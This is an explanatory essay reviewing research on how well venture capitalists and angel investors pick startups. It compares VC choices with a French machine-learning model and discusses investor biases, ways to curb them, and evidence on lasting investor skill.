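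Lyonnet and Stern trained the model on the 84,583 companies from 1998, 2002 and 2006, and tested it on the 37,353 from 2010. Both groups include only companies in industries where VCs had invested. VCs had backed 120 of the test companies, so Lyonnet and Stern compared those 120 with the model's top 120.

| Companies founded in 2010 | All 37,353 | 120 that VCs backed | Model's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
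| Average revenue in year five | €160,000 | €283,000 | €1,343,000 |
| Still in business after five years | 66% | 69% | 91% |
| Later sold or floated | 0.3% | 8% (10 companies) | 3% (4 companies) |

VCs did better than chance. The median company they backed was at the 83rd percentile of the model's predicted chance of a sale or flotation. But the model's picks had almost five times as much revenue as the VCs' picks, a gap of more than five standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to luck.

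The model does less well in the last row of the table, which covers sales and flotations, the deals through which VCs get paid. Even when Lyonnet and Stern trained a model to predict these deals directly, its top 120 companies included 10 that were sold or floated, the same number as among the VCs' picks. They reply that VCs work to bring such deals about, which gives the companies they back an advantage. That is a fair point, but only the revenue figures, and the estimates based on them, show the model ahead.

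The French model was also trained on a little information from the future, because the 2006 companies didn't reach their fifth year until 2011. That made little difference to the results. Lyonnet and Stern mostly report the average logarithm of revenue, a scale on which one extra unit means about 2.7 times as much revenue and a failed company counts as zero. The model's picks averaged 6.05 and the VCs' picks 2.82. The picks of a model trained only on the 1998 and 2002 companies still averaged 5.62.

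### From revenue to returns

To estimate what an investor would have earned, Lyonnet and Stern calculated an imputed multiple for each company:

multiple = share kept × industry's price-to-revenue ratio × revenue in year five / amount invested

Suppose a VC pays €200,000 for 20% of a company, and later share issues reduce the stake to 15%. In year five the company has revenue of €800,000, and companies in its industry usually sell for three times their revenue. The company is then worth €2.4 million and the stake €360,000, so the multiple is 1.8. The study uses each company's own revenue, but the other figures are typical values from PitchBook, mostly for American company sales and French deals.

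| Portfolio | Companies | Average imputed multiple | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that VCs backed | 120 | about 0.70 | |
| Without the lowest-ranked 10% | 108 | 0.76 | +9% |
| Without the lowest-ranked 25% | 90 | 0.79 | +13% |
| Without the lowest-ranked half | 60 | 0.98 | +40% |
| Model's top 1% | 373 | 2.05 | +193% |
| Model's top 120 | 120 | 2.54 | +263% |

Dropping the worse half of the VCs' companies raises the multiple by 40%, but the better half only roughly returns the money invested. The gain may also be partly luck. The averages imply a multiple of about 0.42 for the lower half, 0.56 less than for the upper half. Individual multiples vary so widely (their standard deviation is about 2) that this difference between two groups of 60 is only about one and a half standard errors.

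The imputed figures are also probably too low for the companies that VCs backed. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, gave the researchers the real multiples on 357 deals from 2009 to 2014, not all of them early-stage. The multiples averaged 1.28, although the median deal returned only a third of the money invested. Revenue is a particularly bad guide to companies that sell nothing for years. If a large firm buys a laboratory for its unfinished drug, the investors may make a large profit, but the formula gives them a multiple of zero.

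### Could VCs have funded the model's picks?

Jang and Kaplan object that the French study doesn't identify the companies VCs considered. The survey records which companies received VC money but not which asked for it, and few may have asked. Jang and Kaplan found that about 30% of the startups one Chicago VC firm considered went on to raise at least $1 million of VC money. If the share were similar in France, the 120 funded companies would have come from about 400 that were looking for VC money, whereas the model was choosing from 37,353.

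The model's picks were also unusual companies for a VC to pursue. They started with 6.7 workers on average, compared with 2.3 for VC-backed companies. Only 1% were in high technology, compared with 13% of VC-backed companies, and 5% were motivated by a new idea, compared with 39%. Nine in ten of their founders had already worked in the industry. These look like solid, conventional businesses, which can reach €1 million in revenue quickly and then stay there, but VCs need a few companies to grow far beyond that.

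To answer this, Lyonnet and Stern limit which companies the model can choose. Any company it substitutes for a VC-backed one must match that company in some way, such as industry or region. In the table, the model's lead is the average log revenue of its picks minus that of the VCs' picks.

| Limit on the model's choice | Average log revenue of its picks | Share of its original lead that remains |
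|---|---|---|
| None | 6.05 | 100% |
| Same region | 5.64 | 87% |
| Similar plans for growth, hiring and innovation | 5.38 | 79% |
| Same industry | 5.25 | 75% |
| Similar difficulty in raising money | 5.13 | 72% |
| Same revenue at the start | 4.89 | 64% |
| Same industry, similar growth plans and difficulty in raising money | 3.91 | 34% |
| Same industry and region | 3.90 | 33% |
| Same industry and region, similar difficulty in raising money | 3.35 | 16% |
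| VCs' own picks | 2.82 | 0% |

The model stays ahead under every limit, and Lyonnet and Stern conclude that availability can't fully explain the gap. But most of the lead disappears under the limits that make the replacements most like real VC investments. When the replacements must come from the same industry and region, the gain in the imputed multiple falls from 263% to 50%. Under the tightest limit, the remaining lead in log revenue is 0.53, or about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

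Tight limits can hide some of the VCs' mistakes, because a model that must choose from the same places as the VCs can't find good companies they overlook in unfashionable ones. Lyonnet and Stern therefore treat the unlimited and limited versions as two ends of a range. The true cost of the VCs' misses probably lies between them, nearer the low end, since companies that don't want VC money shouldn't count as misses.

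Some founders of the companies the model picked would probably have accepted a VC investment. Lyonnet and Stern looked at the picks that matched the VCs' companies in industry, growth plans and difficulty in raising money. These founders named outside funding most often when asked about the main obstacles to starting up. More than half had a bank loan in the company's name, and about a tenth had used only their own money. But Lyonnet and Stern acknowledge that founders may have borrowed from a bank either because no VC would see them or because they preferred to keep all their shares.

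The price investors would have paid for the model's picks is also unknown. Lyonnet and Stern calculated how bad the terms would have to be to cancel the model's lead in the imputed multiple. If the picks sold for normal multiples of revenue, the terms would have to be worse than those in 92% of French early-stage deals. If the picks sold for multiples in the bottom fifth, terms worse than those in 66% of deals would be enough. The second case may be closer to the truth, because conventional businesses are more likely than technology companies to sell for low multiples. The researchers expect that VCs would have had the stronger bargaining position, since most of the founders lacked the credentials that attract rival offers.

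These doubts don't apply to the 120 companies that VCs did back, because VCs could clearly invest in them. Among these companies, the model's ranking still separated those that later had high revenue from those that had little. The evidence that VCs make foreseeable bad picks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they miss foreseeable winners, although the large estimated gains come from backing the missed winners.

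### What VCs knew and the model didn't

In both studies, the startups that VCs funded despite a low ranking from the model did worse on average than the higher-ranked ones. The VCs may have seen something good that the database lacks, but if such impressions were reliable enough, these startups would have done well despite their rank. This is evidence against the claim, which investors often make, that a model can't replace meeting the founder. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), VCs tell Davenport that you have to see the passion in a founder's eyes. He takes this as a sign of overconfidence, but the studies' results are a stronger reply.

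VCs might also refuse a highly ranked startup because of private knowledge. They might know, for example, that the founder misses deadlines or quarrels with customers. But Lyonnet and Stern point out that a company's later revenue already reflects such faults, and the model's picks had high revenue anyway. Their argument doesn't cover private knowledge about things that don't show up in revenue, such as a founder's refusal ever to sell the company.

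The effect VC backing would have had on the companies VCs refused is also unknown, but Lyonnet and Stern need only assume that it wouldn't have been very harmful. By the averages in the table, it would have had to cut the revenue of the model's picks by more than €1 million each to erase their lead. Earlier research generally finds that VC backing makes companies grow faster, so this is a modest assumption.

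The possibility that VCs were aiming at something else is harder to rule out. Davenport suggests that they may enjoy working with certain founders, or prefer startups that are easy to justify to their own investors. Such choices would lower returns without being errors of prediction. Lyonnet and Stern tried several measures of success, including revenue after seven years and the chance of being in the top 5% by revenue, and the model's picks beat the VCs' on all of them except whether the startup was sold or floated. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one financial target, but these measures don't cover motives that aren't financial.

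Nobody has shown that the French results carry over to larger markets. Lyonnet and Stern compared seed-funded startups in PitchBook and found that 31% of French ones and 32% of American ones raised later VC money, were sold or went public. American funds supplied slightly more of the money in early French deals than French funds did, 37% against 34%. These figures make it less likely that the mistakes come from inexperienced local investors.

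### Did VCs give too much weight to who the founder was?

The founders VCs chose differed clearly from the founders in the model's top 120.

| Share of founders | All new companies | Companies VCs backed | Model's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| Graduates of an elite school | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |
| Any graduate degree | 15% | 37% | 46% |

These shares can't prove overweighting, because male founders or Parisian ones may really succeed more often. Comparing success rates between groups doesn't settle it either, since the groups differ in many other ways. Lyonnet and Stern therefore adapt a method from research on doctors' decisions. They train a full model that predicts a sale or flotation from all the recorded facts, and a simple model that predicts the same outcome from one fact, such as gender. Then they fit this equation to all the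 test companies:

chance of VC money = a + b₁ × full prediction + b₂ × simple prediction

The full prediction already accounts for any link between gender and success. If VCs weigh gender correctly, the simple prediction adds nothing and b₂ is zero. A positive b₂ means that, of two startups with the same predicted chance of success, VCs are more likely to fund the one whose founder has the favoured trait.

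VCs backed about 0.32% of the companies. Relative to that rate, they were about 1.4 times as likely to back men as the predictions justified (a gap of 0.14 percentage points at equal predicted success), almost twice as likely to back Parisian companies (0.31 points) and three times as likely to back elite graduates (0.68 points). They also overweighted founders who had started a company before, by a factor of about 1.5. Lyonnet and Stern did not find that VCs overweighted the founder's age, nationality, optimism or family background in business. They attribute the pattern to stereotypes of successful founders.

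A separate model, trained to predict which companies received VC money, supports this reading. Given one funded and one unfunded company, it identified the funded one 77% of the time, and 60% of the time when it used only the founder's age, gender and education. When the model that predicts revenue used only those three facts, its picks were much worse. The three facts therefore predict which companies get funded better than they predict which companies do well.

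Davenport ran a similar test on the founder's education and found that American investors overweight it, most of all when the startup is weak. In his data, the words that predicted investment tended to describe the product when the startup was good and the founder when it was poor. Despite their objections, Jang and Kaplan regard their own evidence from the Chicago firm as consistent with overweighting of the team.

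The size of the French estimates is less certain than their direction. Sales and flotations are rare, with 118 among the 37,353 test companies, so the full model's predictions are imprecise. They miss some of what gender or location reveals about success, and the simple prediction then captures the rest, which can make b₂ positive even if VCs weigh the trait correctly. The estimate for elite schools needs the most caution. The survey recorded them only from 2006, and Lyonnet and Stern left the variable out of their main model. If the full model in this test also omitted it, part of the apparent overweighting may reflect the real predictive power of elite schooling.

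Another flaw could have the opposite effect, making the method understate the overweighting. VC money helps companies get sold or go public, so the full model, like the algorithm in the study of 255 angels, may have learned investors' past preferences.

The test also can't separate VCs' choices from founders' choices. If Parisian men with elite degrees are more likely to seek VC money, they will receive more of it than other founders with the same predicted success, even if investors weigh every fact correctly. Lyonnet and Stern accept that some founders may not seek VC money, but argue that this would be a sensible response to how VCs have behaved. They may be right, but separating the two causes would require data on everyone who applied, including how the rejected startups later performed.

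## Which biases distort startup investors' choices, and can they be curbed?

The French VCs backed men, Parisians and elite graduates more often than a model's predictions of success justified. Such a preference is a bias only if it leads investors to worse choices, and researchers look for it in two ways. In experiments, they change one fact about a startup and keep the rest the same, which shows whether the fact sways investors but not whether it should. In outcome tests, they compare the startups that investors funded. If investors accept weaker startups from a group they favour, the funded startups from that group should do worse than the others.

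Outcome tests can mislead when the groups they compare contain different mixes of good and ordinary startups. Suppose VCs fund every startup with at least a 10% chance of success, wherever it is. They find 20 distant startups, 10 with a 10% chance and 10 with a 30% chance, so on average 20% will succeed. They find 40 nearby startups, 30 with a 10% chance and 10 with a 30% chance, so on average 15% will succeed. The nearby startups do worse even though the VCs held both groups to the same standard.

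### Overconfidence

An overconfident investor gives probabilities more extreme than the evidence supports, such as a 60% chance of success to startups when only 20% of them will succeed. In *The nature of information and overconfidence on venture capitalists' decision making*, Zacharakis and Shepherd (2001) found significant overconfidence in 49 of the 51 VCs they tested. The VCs were overconfident both when they felt sure a venture would succeed and when they felt sure it would fail.

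Extra information made the VCs more confident and less accurate. Zacharakis and Shepherd explain that additional facts can contradict one another, and that people use only part of the information while believing they weigh all of it. A VC who spends another week on due diligence may therefore become more confident without being right more often. This applies to more facts of the usual kind, not to a decisive discovery like Meehl's broken leg. When the information came in an unfamiliar form, the VCs' confidence fell, but their accuracy fell more.

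More overconfident VCs were also less accurate, with a correlation of 0.70 in magnitude. Part of that link may be arithmetic, because researchers often measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of forecasts that were right. If two VCs are both 80% confident, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 50%, their scores are 10 and 30 points. The less accurate VC gets the higher score whatever caused the errors. If Zacharakis and Shepherd used such a measure, the correlation can't show that overconfidence made the VCs' forecasts worse.

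They measured accuracy, not returns, but overconfidence could easily reduce returns by leading investors to overpay. Suppose a stake will be worth €10 million if the startup succeeds and nothing if it fails. A VC who puts the chance of success at 30% values the stake at €3 million, but if the true chance is 10%, it is worth €1 million. This VC could rank every startup correctly and still lose money by paying too much. Blohm and colleagues measured overconfidence by the size of an angel's largest investment, which doesn't capture this error.

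There is some evidence that overconfidence can help. *Overconfidence in Venture Capital*, a newsletter article, describes research by Salma Amor and Maher Kool in which overconfident VCs were more likely to have companies go public and raised new funds more quickly. An investor who depends on a few huge successes might well gain by backing long shots that more cautious investors reject. But the number of companies that go public doesn't show how much the VCs paid for their stakes or lost on other investments, and a newsletter's summary is weak evidence.

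Knowing the subject doesn't reliably protect investors from overconfidence. Singh, Aggarwal and Cojuharenco (2015), in *Strike a Happy Medium*, studied VCs who invested in information technology (IT) and found the least overconfidence among those with moderate IT knowledge. They argue that VCs who know little can't see how much they are missing, while VCs who know a lot judge quickly and seldom question themselves. Past successes also inflated confidence least among the moderately knowledgeable VCs. VCs who had past failures were less overconfident, however much they knew about IT.

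### Startups close to home

Local bias is a preference for nearby startups that goes beyond what their prospects justify. Some preference is sensible, because a VC who joins a startup's board has to travel to its meetings. *Local bias in venture capital investments* (Cumming and Dai, 2010) examined American VC investments from 1980 to mid-2009. VCs favoured nearby startups more strongly when they led the deal, when they invested alone, and when they paid in instalments as the startup progressed. The VC has more checking to do in all three cases, so convenience explains the pattern at least as well as prejudice does.

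Researchers disagree about whether local investments do worse. According to CBS News, a study of more than 2,000 VC firms over roughly 30 years found that 14.5% of investments in a firm's home region succeeded, compared with 17% elsewhere. The researchers suggest that VCs demand better prospects from distant startups to make up for the cost of overseeing them. If so, the VCs could be behaving sensibly, since a nearby startup with a slightly lower chance of success may be worth as much once travel and time are counted. *Investment Proximity and Venture Capital Returns*, which covers more than 82,000 investments between 1965 and 2019, instead reports higher returns on closer companies. Both findings could be right, because investments that succeed less often can still earn higher returns.

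*Families in venture capital* (Pelucco, 2026) offers better evidence that part of the preference for local startups is a bias. VC firms run by families favour local startups partly because they know the area and partly out of attachment to home. Their local focus weakened when they most needed strong results, for example before they had raised their next fund. Pressure to perform should not have weakened a preference based only on better knowledge.

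### People like the investor

Franke and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment for *What you are is what you like* (2006), in which they asked 51 respondents to judge invented founding teams with varying features and worked out from the answers how much weight each feature received. VCs favoured teams whose training and professional experience resembled their own. Since the teams were invented, the experiment can't show whether this preference leads to worse investments.

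*Evaluating Venture Technical Competence in Venture Capitalist Investment Decisions* uses real applications from 308 ventures that sought Series A money (usually the first large VC round) from 33 VCs. VCs with more technical competence judged the ventures more accurately. But VCs gave higher ratings to ventures whose competence was close to their own, and those who overrated ventures were more likely to fund ones that later failed.

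Whether similarity is harmful depends on what people share and who shares it. In the table, "success" means the company went public, except in the last row, which also counts companies that were sold.

| What they share | Who shares it | Effect on the choice | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | Founder and VC | About 10% more likely to invest | 2.6 percentage points more likely |
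| University, as undergraduates | Two VCs in one deal | 20.5% more likely to invest together | 22% less likely |
| Ethnic minority group | Two VCs in one deal | 22.8% more likely to invest together | 25% less likely |
| Earlier employer | Two VCs in one deal | More likely to invest together | 18% less likely |
| Politics | Chief executive and VC | More likely to invest | Less likely, and slower |

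The first row comes from *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), which found that a third of American VC deals joined a founder and an investor from the same university. About 6% of the startups in the sample reached an IPO, or stock-market flotation, so an advantage of 2.6 points is large. The tie mattered most when the founder's university was less prestigious and outsiders had less information. The advantage also survived when the connected VC left the firm after investing, which suggests that these VCs were choosing better startups and not just helping them more. Their preference for fellow alumni therefore seems to reflect real information about the startups. It still shuts other founders out, and the paper also found that founders from universities that favour alumni's children in admissions were more than twice as likely to get money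 from an investor who had attended the same university.

The next three rows come from *The Cost of Friendship*, in which Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012) followed 3,510 VCs and 11,895 companies from 1975 to 2003. They found that little of the shortfall arose because similar VCs joined forces on weaker deals. The more likely cause was poor decisions after the investment, perhaps because people who are alike want to agree and pay less attention to outsiders. In the 2016 version of the study, the harm was greatest in early-stage deals. A VC may learn something useful about a founder through old university contacts, but a second investor from the same university may add little to what the first already thinks.

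Wu, Symitsi and Bozos (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing*, matched American VC deals from 2000 to 2021 with records of political donations. VCs were more likely to back chief executives who shared their politics, and those companies were less likely to be sold or to go public. Wu, Symitsi and Bozos attribute this to favouritism. There was no sign that shared politics helped VCs choose companies, whereas there is some sign that a shared university does.

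### Women founders

Ewens and Townsend (2020), in *Are Early Stage Investors Biased Against Women?*, used records of private interactions on AngelList, a website where startups look for investors. Male investors showed less interest in female founders than in male founders who looked similar in the data, while female investors showed more interest in female founders. Neither differences in attitudes to risk nor a special ability to judge or supervise founders of one's own gender seemed to explain this.

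Their outcome test also suggests bias. Among the startups that attracted male investors' interest, those led by men did worse than those led by women, as one would expect if the investors held men to a lower standard. Because the test uses expressions of interest and startup performance instead of actual investments and returns, it doesn't show how much money the bias costs investors. Researchers also disagree about how widely the finding holds, and some have found no discrimination against women founders.

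### The founding team

Investors say that they care most about the team, and a field experiment confirms that they act on that preference. In *Attracting Early Stage Investors* (2017), Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws randomly varied the information about startups in emails to potential investors on AngelList, so any difference in the investors' responses had to come from the information itself. Information about the founding team strongly influenced the decision to invest.

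This is better evidence than a survey, because the investors were responding to real startups and didn't have to explain themselves. It doesn't show that they gave the team too much weight. That would require comparing that weight with how well the team predicts success, as Lyonnet and Stern did in France.

### A lively pitch

Enthusiasm is easier to test in this way because it shows on video. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma collected 1,139 videos from founders' applications to five leading American accelerators between 2010 and 2019. Half of the videos ran for 68 seconds or less. Software analyzed the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, as well as their tone of voice and, from a transcript, their choice of words. Hu and Ma combined these measurements into one score for how positive, warm and passionate each pitch was. When human raters compared pairs of videos, they picked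 the same one as the software 89.5% of the time.

The accelerators funded 8.5% of the startups. A pitch one standard deviation more positive than average raised the chance of funding by three percentage points, a relative increase of about 35%. Of the most positive fifth of pitches, 12.3% won funding, compared with 6.1% of the least positive fifth. Gloomy or angry expressions reduced the chance of funding more than happy ones increased it. Friendly words helped, while founders who talked more about their ability and competitiveness were less likely to be funded.

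To check whether cheerful founders simply ran better startups, Hu and Ma controlled for the founders' education, gender, and work and startup experience. The effect of positivity on funding barely changed. In July 2019, they checked on the startups that had raised money by 2017. Those with more positive pitches had fewer employees, were less likely to have raised more VC money and were more likely to have closed. Hu and Ma think this is because investors demanded more of less enthusiastic founders, so the ones who won funding had unusually strong startups, and not because enthusiasm damages a company.

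Hu and Ma couldn't measure investors' returns because few of the startups had been sold or gone public by 2019. They report a similar negative or unclear pattern among the startups with the most funding or employees. A longer study might still find that lively founders produce more of the rare huge successes.

To learn why lively pitches work, Hu and Ma showed ten videos each to 102 Yale master's students who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. The students earned course credit for choosing startups that did well and for accurate forecasts. They invested more often after positive pitches. A pitch one standard deviation more positive raised their estimate of a startup's chance of survival by two percentage points, from an average of 31%. Among startups that had actually received funding, the same difference in pitch was associated with a survival rate 11.7 points lower.

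Hu and Ma conclude that mistaken beliefs account for 82% of a lively pitch's effect on investors' choices, and that simply liking lively founders accounts for the other 18%. That split depends heavily on the 11.7-point fall, which came from startups that investors had already selected. If liveliness had no bearing on survival, the same calculation would attribute about 40% of the effect to mistaken beliefs. Evidence about survival might correct those beliefs, but it wouldn't change which founders investors enjoy working with.

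Among single-gender teams, a pitch delivered one standard deviation less positively reduced the chance of funding about nine times as much for women's teams as for men's. In mixed teams, only the men's delivery seemed to affect funding, but there were too few of these teams for a firm conclusion.

### A low score doesn't prove restraint

The study of 255 angels couldn't distinguish investors who resisted a bias from those who never had it. This matters because only someone who has resisted a bias can teach another angel how to resist it.

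Most of the evidence on VCs doesn't show whether they learned to curb their biases or whether other differences explain the results. Cumming and Dai found less local bias among VC firms that were older, larger, more experienced and better connected. Such firms may have learned to overcome a preference for nearby startups, but distant founders may also be more likely to seek them out. Singh and colleagues linked failures to lower overconfidence, but the reason is similarly unclear. Failures may make VCs less overconfident, or VCs who forecast cautiously may back different kinds of startup.

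A VC firm can also lose a preference because a partner leaves, without the remaining partners overcoming any bias. Garfinkel and colleagues found that after a partner left, firms became 2.8 percentage points less likely to invest in startups from that partner's university, a fall of 68% relative to the average. The family firms in Pelucco's study come closer to restraint, because their preference for investing at home shrank when acting on it became risky.

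Testing angels before and after a course isn't enough to show that it reduced their bias either. Suppose half of the variation in their overconfidence scores reflects lasting habits and the other half is chance. A trainer selects angels who scored 20 points above average and gives them a course that does nothing. On a second test they will score only about 10 points above average, because the chance factors that raised their first scores won't recur on average, and the course will appear to have halved their bias. Researchers therefore need a comparison group with equally high first scores that didn't take the course.

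### Written forecasts

Zacharakis and Shepherd suggest that VCs should imagine how their assumptions might fail, record how they reach each decision at the time, and use a decision aid that breaks the judgement into parts. Zacharakis and Shepherd didn't test whether these steps reduce overconfidence or improve returns.

Writing down a forecast at least keeps an investor from later remembering it as more accurate than it was. Comparing forecasts with results reveals large errors more reliably than small ones. An angel who gives each of 20 startups a 40% chance of success should expect eight successes. If only two succeed, the angel was almost certainly overconfident, because accurate forecasts would produce two or fewer successes only about once in 280 tries. An angel who gave each startup a 15% chance should expect three successes, and would see two or fewer about 40% of the time even if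 the forecasts were right.

Twenty investments can therefore reveal gross overconfidence but not mild overconfidence, and the median British angel would need a decade to make that many. An angel could get feedback sooner by writing down the chances of nearer events, such as a startup signing a particular customer within six months, and could check dozens of these forecasts in a couple of years. But what the angel learned about their confidence in these small predictions might not apply to predictions of a startup's final value.

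### Scoring one thing at a time

A decision aid that scores each criterion separately could limit the halo effect, in which one good impression improves judgments of everything else. Suppose an angel investor rates the team, product, market, finances and competition out of 10, and a founder's lively pitch adds two points to each score given after it. The startup gains 10 points if the angel scores all five after the pitch, but only two if the angel scores everything except the team from documents beforehand.

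The Canadian analysts came close to testing such a procedure with their list of 37 points. They apparently remained too optimistic, although nobody compared them with analysts who worked without the list. Separate marks also let researchers discover later that the judges in the Nigerian competition should have given more weight to their mark for the owner's ability. Neither the analysts nor the judges were investing their own money.

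Checklist results also depend on who fills them in, as the limited agreement among Katcharovski's evaluators showed. Zacharakis and Shepherd's finding about unfamiliar layouts suggests that a VC who has always judged startups by feel may become less accurate at first when a firm introduces a form, so an investor who tries one on a handful of deals could abandon it too early. A fair trial would give investors time to practise, then compare their choices with those of similar investors who kept their old habits.

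### Independent scores before discussion

Partners at a VC firm can score a startup separately before they talk about it. Averaging their scores then cancels much of the noise. If each partner's rating has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two partners have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of an average of n ratings is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With five partners and a typical error of 20 points on a scale of 100, the benefit depends on how independent they are.

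| How the five partners form their ratings | Correlation of errors, ρ | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0 | 8.9 points |
| After a short conversation | 0.5 | 15.5 points |
| After a confident partner has spoken first | 0.8 | 18.3 points |

The correlations are invented, but they show why the order matters. Once the partners have influenced one another, five opinions give little more information than one. The MIT mentors responded individually, and their combined interest predicted sales in research-heavy industries. However, Scott and colleagues didn't compare them with a group that discussed the ideas first.

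Averaging partners' ratings doesn't remove an error they all share. If all five partners rate lively founders 10 points too high, so will their average. If their biases point in different directions, the panel can reach a fairer verdict without any member becoming less biased. Ewens and Townsend's results suggest that a panel of men and women would partly balance its preferences about founders' gender. The poor record of VCs with similar backgrounds is another reason to choose a mixed panel.

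### Hiding the distracting facts

Investors can also hide some information from themselves until they have made a first judgement. They might read a transcript before watching the pitch, or score a business plan with the founder's name removed. This works without willpower, even on biases they can't feel. But word choice also influenced the accelerators in Hu and Ma's study, so a transcript would remove only part of the founder's charm. Hiding a founder's university would stop favouritism but also discard the information that made shared universities useful to VCs.

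Anonymity doesn't make judges better at choosing startups either. The Nigerian judges never saw the applicants' names, and their total scores still predicted almost nothing. Anonymity can also protect at most the first screening, because an angel who expects to work with a founder for years will insist on meeting them.

### Training

Debiasing training teaches people to recognise an error and gives them practice in avoiding it. A quiz at the end shows only whether they have learned the lesson. To test whether a course changes how angels invest, researchers could adapt Hu and Ma's experiment. They would randomly assign half of a group of angels to take the course, and have both halves judge sets of real pitches before it, a week after it and six months after it. They would then calculate how strongly a pitch's liveliness influenced each angel's choices each time. If the influence fell among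 the trained angels, stayed lower after six months and didn't fall in the other group, that would indicate that the course had reduced the bias.

The researchers would also have to check that the angels' forecasts had improved, because an angel who has learned to distrust charm might overcorrect and reject good founders for being charming. They could measure accuracy immediately by using past pitches with known outcomes, provided the angels didn't recognise the companies.

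## Does experience make an investor a better judge?

A long career gives an investor decades of practice, more than a training course can offer in a few days. In the study of 255 angels, the experienced ones earned more than the newcomers, but this could happen even if experience taught them nothing. Investors who do well early are more likely to keep investing, and founders may offer them better deals. If experience improves judgement, some investors should also consistently do better than others, which is easier to check than whether anyone has learned.

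### Every angel in Norway

Most studies of angel investors rely on surveys or on members of angel clubs, who tend to be richer and keener than other angels. Karlsen, Kisseleva and colleagues (2024), in *Are Some Angels Better than Others?*, used Norwegian tax records, which list every purchase and sale of shares in private companies from 2003 to 2018. They counted as an angel anyone who put at least 10,000 kroner (about $1,667) into somebody else's startup during a funding round. About nine in ten of the 76,338 angels they found made only one investment.

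Of the investments that had ended in a sale or a closure, more than a third lost everything, and about a quarter returned more than they cost. The best tenth returned more than three times the money invested, and the best 1% returned fifty times. These few winners raised the average return to about twice the money invested.

Karlsen and colleagues then split the variation in returns into differences between angels and differences between investments by the same angel. They attribute about 41% to differences between angels. That would be a lot of lasting skill, but the figure may include luck because each angel made so few investments. If all angels were equally good and each made two investments, some would still have better averages than others by chance. The variance of those averages (the square of their typical spread) would be half the variance of single investments. Unless the researchers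 remove this effect, the method would attribute 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or a third, of the variation to differences between equally good angels.

A better test of lasting skill is whether an angel's return on one investment predicts the return on the next. It did so weakly in Norway, where an angel whose previous investment returned 10% more earned roughly 0.7% more on the next one. If lasting differences between angels explained 41% of the variation, the gain should have been about 4%. An angel's latest investment also predicted the next return about three times as strongly as the one before it. If the cause were a permanent ability, both should predict it equally well, so some of the link may come from something temporary, such as good contacts.

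Better angel investors seem to get their higher returns from big winners, not from avoiding losses. Karlsen and colleagues ranked angels by the return that their background predicted. The top third were 1.2 percentage points more likely than the middle third to have an investment among the best 5%, but only 0.2 points more likely to earn a moderate return. The researchers used the same investments to work out which backgrounds predict high returns and to test those predictions, so the gap would probably be smaller among new investments.

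### A few VCs earn most of the profits

The profits of professional investors are even more concentrated. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) uses archived company websites and commercial databases to trace the careers of just over 103,000 people at American VC firms from 1996 to 2025. Most of them were never credited with a deal, and the profit estimates cover 12,151 VCs. The top 5%, about 600 people, made 90% of the $1.2 trillion in net profits, and the top 1% made 57%.

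Profits could be this concentrated even if every VC were equally good at choosing startups. Suppose 1,000 VCs each back eight startups, about the average number in the study, and choose them at random. One startup in 200 returns 400 times the money, and the rest return nothing. The chance that a VC holds at least one winner is 1 − 0.995^8, or 3.9%, so about 39 of the 1,000 VCs would make all the profits by luck.

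Repeated success is stronger evidence of skill. Jackson and Strebulaev counted an investment as a success if the company went public, reached a valuation of $1 billion, or sold for at least five times the capital it had raised. They compared investments from the same year, state and industry. A VC with one earlier success was 1.8 percentage points more likely to succeed than a VC with none, and a VC with five or more was 6.7 points more likely. About 14% of all investments succeeded, so 6.7 points is a large advantage.

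The researchers take this as a sign of skill that individual VCs carry from deal to deal. Several traits in the VCs' education and earlier work predicted successful investments, but the researchers found no link between the VCs' education or earlier work and what their funds returned to outside investors after fees. They suggest that successful VCs may charge enough to keep the gains for themselves, or that the data on funds are too limited to show a link.

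### Portfolios picked at random

Another way to test investors' judgement is to compare their portfolios with randomly chosen ones. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) does this using Crunchbase data on 26,522 startups and 8,249 investors. Suppose a VC backed a German software startup in 2016 and a French health startup in 2018. The researchers replace each with a random startup that raised money in the same year, industry group and region, then calculate how the new portfolio did. They repeat this 1,000 times for every investor. The random portfolios match the real ones in timing, sector, region and size, and differ only in the companies they hold.

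Crunchbase doesn't record what investors earned, so the researchers divided the money each startup raised in its next round by the money it raised in the current one. A startup that raises €2 million and then €5 million scores 2.5, and one that raises nothing more within three years scores zero.

The real portfolios looked much like the random ones. They were no more likely to average a score of five or above, and the only detectable difference was that slightly fewer of them did very badly.

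Knicker and colleagues also checked whether the most successful investors did better than luck would allow. If 1,000 people toss a coin ten times, one of them will probably get ten heads, so the researchers compared the best investor with the best random portfolio, the second best with the second best, and so on down to the worst. Even the top investors did no better than the top random portfolios, and most did slightly worse.

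Similarly, *Predicting success in the worldwide start-up network* (2019) found that investors who focused on very early startups succeeded about as often as if they had chosen at random. Intel Capital succeeded about 40% of the time, but it buys into more mature companies, whose growth is easier to measure. A fair benchmark therefore has to compare deals at the same stage.

### What the random benchmark can miss

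The benchmark can't show whether VCs as a group choose well. It draws only on startups that VCs funded, so its average equals the VCs' actual average by construction. Even if every VC chose far better than an amateur, they would still look like random pickers, because the random portfolios are made of other VCs' choices. Matching by year, sector and region also hides any skill in spotting a promising industry early.

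Small differences in skill between VCs are hard to see too. Suppose the scores of single startups have a standard deviation of 4, and each VC holds five. Luck alone gives the portfolio averages a standard deviation of 4 / √5, or 1.79. If VCs also differ in skill, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total rises to √(1.79² + 0.3²), or 1.81. That increase of just over 1% would be too small to notice on a graph. But if the average portfolio scores 1.5, a VC whose skill is one standard deviation above average would score 1.8, a 20% advantage that would be worth a lot of money if it lasted.

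The best random portfolios may also be too high a benchmark, because drawing startups with replacement makes those portfolios more extreme. The same winning startup can appear twice in one random portfolio, while a real VC can back it only once in a given round.

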